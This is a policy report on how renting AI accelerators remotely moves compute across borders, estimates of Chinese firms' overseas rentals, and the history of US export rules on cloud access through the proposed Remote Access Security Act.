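# Remote cloud access as a transfer of AI compute that moves no hardware

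## How renting AI chips moves computing power across borders

Remote cloud access is the use, over the internet, of computers that somebody else owns and runs. The most important hardware for artificial intelligence is accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs. Companies need the computing power of these chips, called AI compute, to train and run models. A company can buy accelerators or rent them remotely for anything from an hour to several years. The chips may be in one country, the renter in a second and the renter's parent company in a third.

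Governments that restrict or track AI chips have mostly monitored where the chips are shipped and located. In a rental, a different company starts using the chips while they stay in the same racks. Whether states should notify one another when the user changes is an open policy question, and the answer depends partly on what each party does in a rental.

In a hypothetical case, a Japanese company owns 2,000 Nvidia H100s in a Malaysian data center, where a Malaysian operator runs them. A reseller in Singapore leases all 2,000 for 90 days to a subsidiary of a company headquartered in China. The subsidiary could be incorporated in any of these countries or in another. The lease comes to 4.32 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one accelerator reserved or used for one hour. Chinese companies do rent chips abroad in practice.

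### What the tenant gets

On the first day, the subsidiary, which is the tenant, receives a set of credentials. Its engineers use these to log in, from wherever they work, to a cluster, a group of machines that each hold several accelerators and are joined by fast links so that thousands of chips can work on one job. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes a fairly typical version of this service. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out accelerators, ran 43 data centers at the end of 2025. It offers machines as "bare metal", without the software layer that usually divides one computer among several customers. It also provides tools for queuing jobs and spreading them over the cluster, and storage that can feed training data to the chips fast enough to keep them busy.

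The tenant uploads its data and code and starts training. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers needed to run the model. Weights are ordinary files that the tenant can copy out. CoreWeave sells private connections at 10, 100 and 400 gigabits per second and has a program that reduces or waives fees for moving data. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Copying it at full speed takes about 27 minutes over the slowest of those connections and 40 seconds over the fastest.

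### Service layers and booking terms

How much the customer controls depends on the layer of service it buys. The standard definitions come from the US standards agency NIST, where Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, separated three of them:

- **Infrastructure as a service (IaaS).** The customer gets processing, storage and networks and can run any software on them, including its own operating system.
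- **Platform as a service (PaaS).** The customer deploys its own applications with languages and tools that the provider supports. It controls the applications but not the servers or the operating system.
- **Software as a service (SaaS).** The customer uses the provider's finished application, perhaps through a web browser, and controls little beyond a few settings. A chatbot subscription is of this kind.

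The Malaysian lease is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the layer that gives a tenant the most freedom to train its own model, though some platform services come close. The provider keeps control of the underlying hardware in all three layers of cloud service (infrastructure, platform and software).

Booking terms also determine how far ahead anybody knows who the user will be. With reserved capacity, a customer commits to a set number of chips for a set period. Most of CoreWeave's customers sign multi-year contracts of this kind and pay whether or not they use the chips. At the end of 2025, the average contract length, weighted by size, was about five years. With on-demand capacity, a customer starts machines when it wants them, if any are free, and pays for the time it uses.

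Shorter reservations are a standard retail product. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells blocks of GPU time for which the customer picks the dates, the number of machines and their type. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* lets a customer book a block up to eight weeks ahead, or one that starts in 30 minutes, and hold up to 256 machines at once. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML expands to P4d instances* (2024) equates 64 machines with 512 GPUs, so 256 machines of that size would hold 2,048. The longest booking was then 14 days, but AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML is now available* (2025) puts the limit at six months. A lease of 2,000 accelerators for 90 days would therefore fit within the limits of this standard product.

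A reservation has a customer, a quantity and a start date before the first job runs, so any required notification can include these details. On-demand use may leave only a record after the fact.

### What each party can see and switch off

**The chip designer** is first in the chain but has little control over a rented chip. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's GPUs contain no mechanism for disabling them remotely. Nvidia does offer data centers monitoring software that can detect where GPUs are, but customers have to opt in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. The software cannot change how the GPUs are configured, and its agent collects only data on the state of the machines. Nvidia might learn from it that 2,000 H100s are running hot in Malaysia, but not who is using them.

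**The chip owner**, here the Japanese company, knows whom it contracted with and what it earns. If others run the machines, it may have no administrator's password and may see only as much of the tenant's activity as its contract entitles it to. Its power is mostly legal. It can refuse to renew a contract, or end one that another party has broken.

**The data center landlord** provides the building, electricity and cooling, and may be a different company from the operator. The landlord can see how much power a hall draws and who enters it. CoreWeave has warned investors that in some leased buildings it may not control the generators and fuel tanks, and could depend on the landlord to restore power after an outage, according to the property news outlet Bisnow. A landlord can in principle cut the power to a hall, but this is a crude measure because it may cut off every customer there.

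**The operator** runs the machines and grants access to them. It sees more than anyone except the tenant. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with providers and their privacy policies to work out what operators can see. An operator holds the customer's name, billing address, payment details and internet addresses, much of which a determined customer can fake. It also knows what hardware the customer booked and for how many hours, which is very hard for the customer to fake. It measures power consumption and traffic between machines for its own maintenance, and some operators also log how hard each chip is working. It does not normally see the code or the training data, because providers design their services to keep these private.

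An operator can often use hardware measurements alone to tell what kind of job is running. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads of ten model types with 95% accuracy. They doubt that this result would carry over to a commercial data center, because researchers had mostly generated the test data by running the jobs themselves, and because a 5% error rate may be too high when each false alarm goes to a regulator. A customer with a reason to hide can also disguise its work, though this would probably reduce performance.

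Cloud operators can cut off a customer much more easily than they can identify what the customer is using the chips for. They routinely suspend accounts, but to block one model while the rest of the account keeps running, they would have to look at the customer's code or data.

**The reseller** buys or brokers capacity and sells it on. In the Malaysian case, it signs the contract with the subsidiary, takes the payment and can suspend the service it sells. The operator's customer file may contain only the reseller's name, so an operator that wants to know more has to ask. Heim and colleagues suggest that even a provider dealing directly with a well-funded customer determined to conceal information may need to investigate ownership as deeply as banks do for risky clients.

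**The tenant** sees its own code, data and weights and can stop a job, delete it or move it elsewhere. If it offers a service on the rented chips, it also decides who can use it. **The end user** of such a service, such as a person using a chatbot or a ministry analysing documents, sees only the answers and may not know which country the chips are in. The other parties may have no record of the end user.

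One company may be able to switch the chips off while another, in a different country, knows who is using them. In the hypothetical example, the Malaysian operator can shut off the chips more easily, but the Singapore reseller has better customer records.

### How a rental differs from a shipment

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that export controls on chips are blunt because a shipment is physical and lasting. Once a chip has left, the exporting country cannot take it back or control its use, and a buyer can pool small lots of chips that were harmless separately. A provider that rents out compute can limit it or shut it off at any point, and already measures how much each customer uses. On this argument, a government that cares about who gets AI compute should prefer rentals to sales, provided that it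 can see the rentals.

The argument is sound as far as the chips go, but it depends on who controls access. A government can have access revoked if the operator falls under its law or is willing to cooperate. The Malaysian operator has no general duty to act on a request from the Japanese or US government, and it may learn of the problem late.

A larger difficulty is that revoking access only takes away the remaining hours. If the operator cuts the subsidiary off on day 60, the subsidiary loses the last third of its lease but keeps every file it copied out by day 59. If one of those files holds a finished model, the subsidiary already has what it rented the chips to produce. Nobody can take that model back, though newer ones may overtake it.

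The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US controls on exports with both civilian and military uses, addressed this problem in January 2025. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS told IaaS providers to ask, in certain cases, whether a customer intended to export the model it had trained. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the warning sign BIS had in mind was a provider in the United States training an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then handing over the weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

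When a rental lasts 90 days, the timing of any notice to another government matters. Notice in the first week can still lead to a question, a protest or a suspension, but after day 90 it is too late to suspend access because the rental has ended.

### Why a list of chips and sites stays accurate

Suppose Malaysia keeps a careful register of AI accelerators and shares it with its neighbors. One entry lists 2,000 H100s with their serial numbers, the address of the data center and the name of the Japanese owner. A Malaysian university is using the chips one day, and a Chinese company's subsidiary leases them the next. The entry doesn't record who uses the chips, so it remains accurate and no one has a reason to correct it.

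Better tracking of hardware would not detect this kind of transfer. The proposed US Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of advanced chips, by inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). One option in the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). An auditor who visited the Malaysian site during the lease would count 2,000 chips and find none missing. That is the right result for a law against smuggling, but the count would not show who was logged in.

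Cloud services make such changes easy by design. In Mell and Grance's definition of cloud computing, the provider pools its machines and reassigns them among customers as demand shifts, and customers can obtain capacity without dealing with a person. A new lease is the most obvious route, but the tenant might also let an affiliate use part of its cluster, or a Chinese company might buy a tenant that was Malaysian when it signed, in which case even the customer's name stays the same. All of these are tenancy changes, meaning changes in who may use a given block of rented compute, including changes in who owns the tenant.

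The United States has begun to regulate remote access to AI chips. BIS (2026) presented its rule of November 2026 as a step toward aligning the controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule can apply even without a new shipment from abroad, when a data center that already holds the chips starts to serve companies headquartered in China on a significant scale. But the rule creates a licensing duty that companies owe to the US government, and does not require governments such as those of Malaysia, Singapore and Japan to share information with one another.

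When the subsidiary logs in, companies in three countries each have part of the information. The owner in Japan knows which chips they are and what its own contract says, the operator in Malaysia knows how heavily the chips are used, and the reseller in Singapore knows who is paying. Their governments may know none of this. Should one of those governments have to notify the others, or the United States, where the chips were designed, that 2,000 accelerators have a new user?

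## How much foreign computing power Chinese companies rent

Chinese companies appear to rent a large amount of AI compute from foreign providers, which strengthens the case for a duty to report rentals. Researchers' central estimates range from the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100s to about a million. These estimates rely heavily on news reports, tenders and company announcements because there is no published official count.

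Because chips differ in speed, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a method from the research group Epoch AI, which divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's. A B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s.

### How the 670,000 figure is built

The 670,000 figure comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026), a post in the newsletter The Substrate. It is the low end of a very wide range, and King based it on the rentals that journalists and other public sources had reported by May 2026.

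The high end is about 9 million. King reached it by subtraction:

1. Chip companies sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 through 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates.
2. Taking out sales to China, and to companies that don't sell cloud services, leaves about 16 million.
3. Taking out the capacity that cloud providers set aside for leading US AI laboratories leaves about 11 million.
4. Sorting through the buyers that Epoch AI groups as "Other" brings the total to about 9 million.

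The 9 million figure is roughly everything that was available to rent, so Chinese companies could hold all of it only if almost nobody else rented any. This upper limit is also uncertain, because Epoch AI infers who owns Nvidia's chips largely from earnings commentary, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000, if the reports are accurate.

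King attaches no probability to this range, so it is not a statistical error range. Even the low end isn't a guaranteed minimum, because some reports may be wrong and others describe capacity that isn't running yet. For example, King writes that China "is renting, or will be renting" compute in Malaysia.

The think tank IAPS uses the figure in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, its brief on a bill that would clarify BIS's power over cloud access. It calculates that 670,000 H100-equivalents would raise China's total access to advanced AI compute by about 60%, which implies a base of around 1.1 million. ChinaTalk's base is larger, at about 1.8 million, of which 904,000 came from Chinese chipmakers, 460,000 were imported legally and 452,000 were smuggled in. On that base, the same rentals would add 37%. The 60% is therefore less certain than the 670,000, which is already a rough estimate.

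### Other estimates

ChinaTalk also estimated remote access directly and got a median of 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It gave each known project a range of possible sizes and ran a simulation that drew values at random from those ranges. The largest source of variation was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that links ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, with the American cloud provider Oracle. ChinaTalk then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals, so part of the gap between its estimate and King's comes from a guess about how much reporters have missed.

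ChinaTalk's second *How Much Compute Does China Have?* article estimated China's total compute, rented and owned, from demand. It calculated that China needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents to train its models and serve their users. It then assumed that only 20% of the total stock was in use at any moment, which gave 2.8 million, the same total as in the first article. I find the match less convincing because the estimate ranges from 1.9 million if 30% is in use to 5.6 million if 10% is. Counting workloads also doesn't show which of the chips are abroad.

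The most recent estimate is from October 2026, when the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's rented compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents for the year, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The forecast assumed that earlier trends would continue, which the US rule of November 2026 has since made unlikely.

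The three figures for rented compute are close, but they support each other less than they seem to, because King and ChinaTalk both relied on public reporting of many of the same deals. A mistake in that reporting would affect both figures.

### Rentals by named companies

The best-documented rental looks a lot like the Malaysian example. Nscale, a British company, gives Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, access to more than 2,000 B200s in a Norwegian data center. Spring supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Morales (2026) reported this from company filings in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. Nscale's filings for a US share listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

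Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, also used Nvidia A100s and H100s through AWS. Reuters journalists found this in Chinese tenders, according to an article by the policy researcher Michelle Nie reproduced in Chip Briefing's *On remote access compute* (2026).

The evidence for most of the larger rentals comes from unnamed sources quoted in newspapers. The Wall Street Journal's sources described a plan for ByteDance to use a $2.5 billion cluster in Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Aolani Cloud, which has leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, would own and operate the cluster. Aolani told the newspaper that it had roughly $100 million of hardware, or 4% of the planned cluster's value, and it is unclear who would fund the rest.

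ByteDance's dealings with Oracle are older. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) credited those dealings with making Johor the world's second-largest AI hub.

Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). It is also reportedly renting 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia for about $7 billion over five years, which works out at $1.60 per chip-hour. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, put the price 43% below the standard rate for an H100 and noted that neither company had said which chips they were. The low price could reflect older chips or a bulk discount. The Financial Times has since reported that Nscale has about $3 billion of leasing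 deals with Chinese customers, including Tencent and ByteDance, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

Less is public about Alibaba. According to TechSpot, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, and that Chinese companies had moved steadily toward foreign clusters since April 2025. DAMAC, an Emirati company, has reportedly supplied Alibaba with Nvidia compute. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* that DAMAC cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the new US rule took effect.

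| Tenant | Place | Operator | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, through Spring | Norway | Nscale | Over 2,000 B200s | Company filings (Morales) |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | Aolani Cloud | 36,000 Blackwell chips, planned | Unnamed sources (Tom's Hardware) |
| ByteDance | Indonesia | Not named | Over 7,000 B200s, under consideration | Press report (Tom's Hardware) |
| ByteDance | Johor, Malaysia | Oracle | Unknown | Industry analysts (Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues) |
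| Tencent | Not given | A Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | Think tank (Carnegie Endowment) |
| Tencent | Southeast Asia | Oracle | 100,000, type undisclosed | Press report (Downing) |
| Tencent | Indonesia | Nscale | 6,000 GB300s | Unnamed sources (AIAIAI.FYI) |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Singapore and Malaysia | Non-Chinese operators | Unknown | Unnamed sources (TechSpot) |
| Shenzhen University | Not given | AWS | A100s and H100s, number unknown | Procurement documents (Chip Briefing) |

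Thailand is missing from the table because there seems to be no public report of a rental there with a named tenant and a chip count. Chinese cloud companies are nevertheless expanding there, as well as in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026).

At 2.5 H100s per Blackwell chip, the Blackwell chips in the table come to about 165,000 H100-equivalents. Tencent's 100,000 chips from Oracle would add 100,000 if they are H100s and 250,000 if they are B200s. The total is between 265,000 and 415,000, including capacity that is only planned or under consideration. That is roughly 40% to 60% of King's figure of 670,000, although some of these deals came to light after King wrote. The Norwegian rental, which has the firmest evidence, comes to about 5,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 1% of King's figure.

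### Rentals and smuggled chips

These rentals were generally lawful when the companies agreed to them. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment described such arrangements as neither clandestine nor illicit under US law at the time. The November rule now requires licenses for many of them.

Smuggling is a separate route, though its estimated size is similar. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Those chips are physically in China, while the 670,000 in King's estimate are rented from cloud providers. It is reasonable to add the two estimates together, but their similarity is not evidence that either is correct.

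The same companies can appear in reports about renting computing power abroad and in reports about shipping hardware to China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell technology in a Shanghai data center with links to the founder of Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian cloud company. That report raises a question about how the hardware reached Shanghai rather than about rentals.

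### How much Chinese laboratories depend on rented chips

According to 정, IFP estimated that remote access supplies about 24% of Chinese AI companies' compute and smuggled chips another 22%. This average probably understates how much some laboratories depend on rentals, because the rented chips include some of the most advanced ones.

Chinese companies seem able to use much of this compute for large training runs, since the fast links that training needs are inside the cluster. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubted this because of delays in sending data over long distances.

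The most specific evidence of dependence concerns Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory that makes the Kimi models. It reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to foreign compute. Another laboratory, Z.ai, was having trouble developing GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November 2026. Both reports come from Reuters, as relayed by 정. Moonshot has a stake in the outcome, so its forecast is better evidence that the company is worried than of how long the delay would be.

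In late 2026, before the rule came out, some Chinese companies were contacting foreign data centers to reserve Nvidia capacity, three unnamed people told Reuters in a report carried by AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). One major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to secure capacity, and smaller laboratories were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). By December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving money budgeted for Nvidia technology to Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). This shift suggests that they expect to lose some access, but it doesn't establish that Chinese chips can do the same work.

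Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers. If Nvidia measured this by revenue, Nscale would have fallen far short of it in 2025.

### What public sources cannot settle

Cloud providers have the best data on how much computing power Chinese companies rent, but they publish little of it. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. It found even less information about the neoclouds, newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. King was not aware of any provider that shares such figures with the US government.

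The rentals that become public are not a representative sample. The Norwegian one came to light because Nscale wanted to sell shares in the United States, and the one in Shenzhen because a university published its tenders. A private laboratory that rents from a private provider may produce neither a share-offering document nor a tender. Especially little is known about rentals inside the United States, because most of the reporting has been about Southeast Asia.

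Reports of deals often omit details needed to estimate the total computing power rented. A contract for 36,000 chips is weak evidence of how many are running today, and a price isn't enough to identify the chip model. When a provider leases from another company, two reports may describe the same machines under different names. Public sources rarely show whether a tenant is training a model or answering users' questions.

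In August 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still mapping how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. The Biden administration had proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers be required to identify their foreign customers, but the requirement had still not taken effect.

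## How US rules treated foreign cloud customers from 2009 to October 2026

In 2009, BIS decided that American cloud providers need not know who their foreign customers are. It concluded that renting out computing power is not an export. BIS kept that position for almost 18 years, and most US measures on foreign cloud customers in that time were attempts to work around it.

### Why renting out computing power was not an export

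The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and sometimes explains them in advisory opinions, which are letters answering companies' questions. In its first opinion on cloud computing, issued in January 2009, BIS argued that a provider of computing capacity exports nothing to its customer (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). The EAR cover goods, software and technology that somebody ships or transmits, and the provider sends the customer none of these. Because the service was outside the EAR, the provider also did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

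There were exceptions. A provider that sent controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to the customer was exporting them. An American provider also needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist certain work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons. Knowing included being aware of a high probability that the service would do so, but a provider with no duty to ask questions would seldom learn that much.

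The letter also said that if a foreign user sent the results of a computation out of the United States, the provider would not normally be the exporter, because the user got the main benefit. The user could not be the exporter either, because the EAR's definition covered only persons in the United States. By that logic, nobody is the exporter when a foreign tenant copies a trained model out of an American data center.

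License Exception APP let companies send powerful computers to some countries without an individual license, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or remotely. BIS decided that even this existing limit on remote users did not apply to a cloud in which a job might run on many machines and nobody could tell which ones a given person was using. That reasoning suits the general-purpose clouds of 2009 better than a modern AI lease, because an operator that reserves 2,000 accelerators for one customer for 90 days can tell which machines the customer has.

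The second opinion, dated January 11, 2011 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinions*, concerned deemed exports. When controlled technology is released to a foreign national inside a country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. BIS found that a cloud provider did not need a deemed-export license for its foreign IT staff, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). The opinion covered the provider's employees rather than its customers, but it followed from the same view that the provider does not export what its customers store.

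The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), extended the argument to software. A foreign user who runs a program on an American server sends data in and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country. This held even when foreign governments used encryption software that they would have needed a license to download. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* criticized the reasoning as too literal, because the remote user can do everything a user with an installed copy can, perhaps with a slight lag.

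The same criticism applies to chips, since a cloud customer can train the same model on a rented H100 as on one it owns. But BIS had a textual reason for its position, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, now its main legal authority, covers exports, reexports and transfers within a country and does not mention remote access.

### Chip controls and the customer-identification proposal

The opinions mattered much more after October 2022, when BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wrote in 2023 that a Chinese cloud company could, for example, buy restricted chips for a data center in Virginia, because nothing would leave the United States.

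The only legal basis CSET found in the EAR for restricting cloud access was the controls on "US persons", which limit what Americans and American companies may support abroad even when they export nothing. BIS could arguably have extended these controls to cloud services for Chinese users. But they apply only to people who know what they are supporting, and providers did not have to find out where their customers were or which chips they used. BIS could have penalized a provider only after discovering that the provider had known. Controls that depend on knowledge give providers a reason not to ask for this information unless another rule requires them to collect it. CSET also warned that foreign providers might remove Americans from their China sales teams to avoid the controls.

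In October 2023, BIS tightened the chip controls and applied them to companies anywhere in the world if they or their ultimate parent companies were headquartered in a D:5 country. D:5 countries, which include China, are those under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore now needed a license to receive an H100, but it could still rent one. BIS acknowledged that Chinese companies could use IaaS to get around the controls and asked the public how it should respond.

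The Commerce Department, of which BIS is part, proposed a response in January 2024. It based the proposal on emergency economic powers rather than on export law, so it did not have to argue that a rental was an export. The proposal contained two duties for American IaaS providers:

- **Customer identification.** A provider would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. It would also have to make sure that its foreign resellers did the same.
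- **Training reports.** A provider would have to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated amount of computation and the expected dates of the training run. The provider would normally have 15 days to file.

The identification duty applies to all foreign customers from the start, but the duty to report training depends on the provider learning what a customer is doing, which providers usually avoid looking at.

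The executive order behind the training reports set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which researchers usually count as floating-point operations (FLOP). In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the 90-day lease of 2,000 H100s in the Malaysian example could perform at most about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 15% of the threshold, so it would not have required a training report even with an American provider.

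President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The revocation did not affect the identification duty, which rested on an order from January 2021, but the department still had not completed the rule by August 2026.

### The Diffusion Rule and the May 2025 statement

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license to ship advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with exemptions for 18 close partners, and capped shipments to most other countries. BIS measured the cap in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Most countries were allowed 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

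The allowance depended mainly on where the chips were. In the Malaysian example, an ordinary license for the 2,000 H100s would have used about 4% of Malaysia's allowance, whoever the tenant was.

BIS gave up enforcement on May 13, 2025, two days before most of the duties were to begin, but left the text in the EAR until November 2026. In January 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie was still reminding clients that BIS had not formally rescinded it. For 18 months, companies could not tell from the regulations alone which duties applied to them. Such uncertainty would badly weaken a reporting system that relied on foreign operators to read and follow US rules.

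On the same day in May, BIS issued a policy statement on training AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries. It warned that suppliers might need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign IaaS provider if they knew that the provider would use the chips to train models for such companies and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered chips already abroad and Americans who supported the training.

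The statement did not cover ordinary commercial training for a Chinese company, and export controls did not generally bar cloud rentals for that purpose until November 2026, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But the statement tied a chip's license to who later rented the chip, a link that BIS used more fully in January 2026.

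### The remote-user list of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) is the nearest existing model for a declaration of tenants, though its main purpose was to relax controls. BIS had normally refused licenses to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, under a policy called a presumption of denial. From January 15, 2026, it would consider each application on its merits if the applicant supplied certain certifications, several of which concern remote users of the chips.

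| Subject | What the applicant must supply |
|---|---|
| Remote users | A list of intended IaaS users that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there |
| Barred users | Confirmation that no military or military-intelligence user, and no party on certain US blacklists, will get remote access |
| Customer checks | A description of the recipient's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, by which it establishes who its customers are |
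| Trained models | Verification that an IaaS provider will not pass weights trained on the chips to users missing from the license, or without BIS's authorization |
| Trained algorithms | Verification that an IaaS provider will not give barred users remote access to them |
| Site | A description of physical security |
| Hardware | Performance figures, the number of units already shipped to US customers, and confirmation that an independent American laboratory will test each shipment |

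The applicant is usually a chip seller and may never deal with the tenants, so BIS requires it to get the tenants' names from the company receiving the chips or from anyone else in the transaction who knows them. This puts the legal duty on a company within reach of US law, while the information comes from the company with the customer records. BIS promised to routinely check relevant parts of the certifications, using any method it considers appropriate.

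The applicant files the certifications with its license application or commits to filing them before export. BIS can therefore have the names before the chips leave the United States, earlier than it would under a duty that began with a lease. However, the list covers only intended users, while a data center may run the chips for years and some customers book capacity half an hour before they need it.

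The rule does not require updates to the customer list. For example, a cloud company in Beijing that listed five customers would not have to declare a sixth that arrived three months after delivery, unless BIS had made updates a condition of the company's individual license. The clause on model weights may be a partial safeguard, because on a strict reading the sixth customer could train a model but not take the weights away without BIS's permission.

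The list must identify each user, but the rule doesn't require other details, such as how many chips the customer will use, for how long or for what work. The rule sets no minimum size, so if the cloud company expects one customer to rent a single H200 for an afternoon and another to rent 2,000 for a year, both belong on the list. German customers don't. The list also leaves out some D:5 countries, such as Libya, although the rule uses the full D:5 group in its ownership test for the testing laboratories.

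The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, and only to chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Chips made abroad must first enter the United States, at a 25% duty, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. When a Chinese company leases chips in Malaysia, Norway or Japan, no such export takes place. The list therefore covers rentals of chips that BIS has already allowed into China, but not the overseas rentals that make up the estimates of Chinese access.

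BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That cannot be enough time to trace the ultimate parents of a large cloud company's customers, a test that BIS explained in guidance in May 2026. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm that advises exporters, expected licenses to go to those with the "courage and wherewithal to apply". It also considered the certifications themselves risky, because exporters have to vouch for facts they learn from others.

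The lists have had little practical testing. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licenses and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. License applications are generally exempt from public disclosure, so outsiders cannot judge how complete any list was. BIS and the other US agencies that review licenses receive the names, but the rule does not provide for sharing them with another government.

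### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress have tried to address the 2009 position by adding remote access to the Export Control Reform Act. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025. The House passed it on January 12, 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access to controlled items and impose penalties. Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a narrower version, S. 3519, in December 2025 with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors.

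The differences are mostly in how the House's *Remote Access Security Act* and the Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) define remote access:

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and persons tied to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia |
| Items | Anything subject to US jurisdiction under the Act | Items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
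| Services | Any network connection | IaaS only |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Risk | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | After 10 years |

The choice of services is the most disputed of these differences, but the others would matter just as much to a reporting duty. A rule about who holds computing power should not depend on where the engineers work, but under the Senate text, a Chinese company's employees in California could log in to chips in Virginia without engaging in "remote access". The subsidiary in the Malaysian example might also avoid the definition by having its engineers work in Malaysia, if "where the item is physically located" means the country rather than the building.

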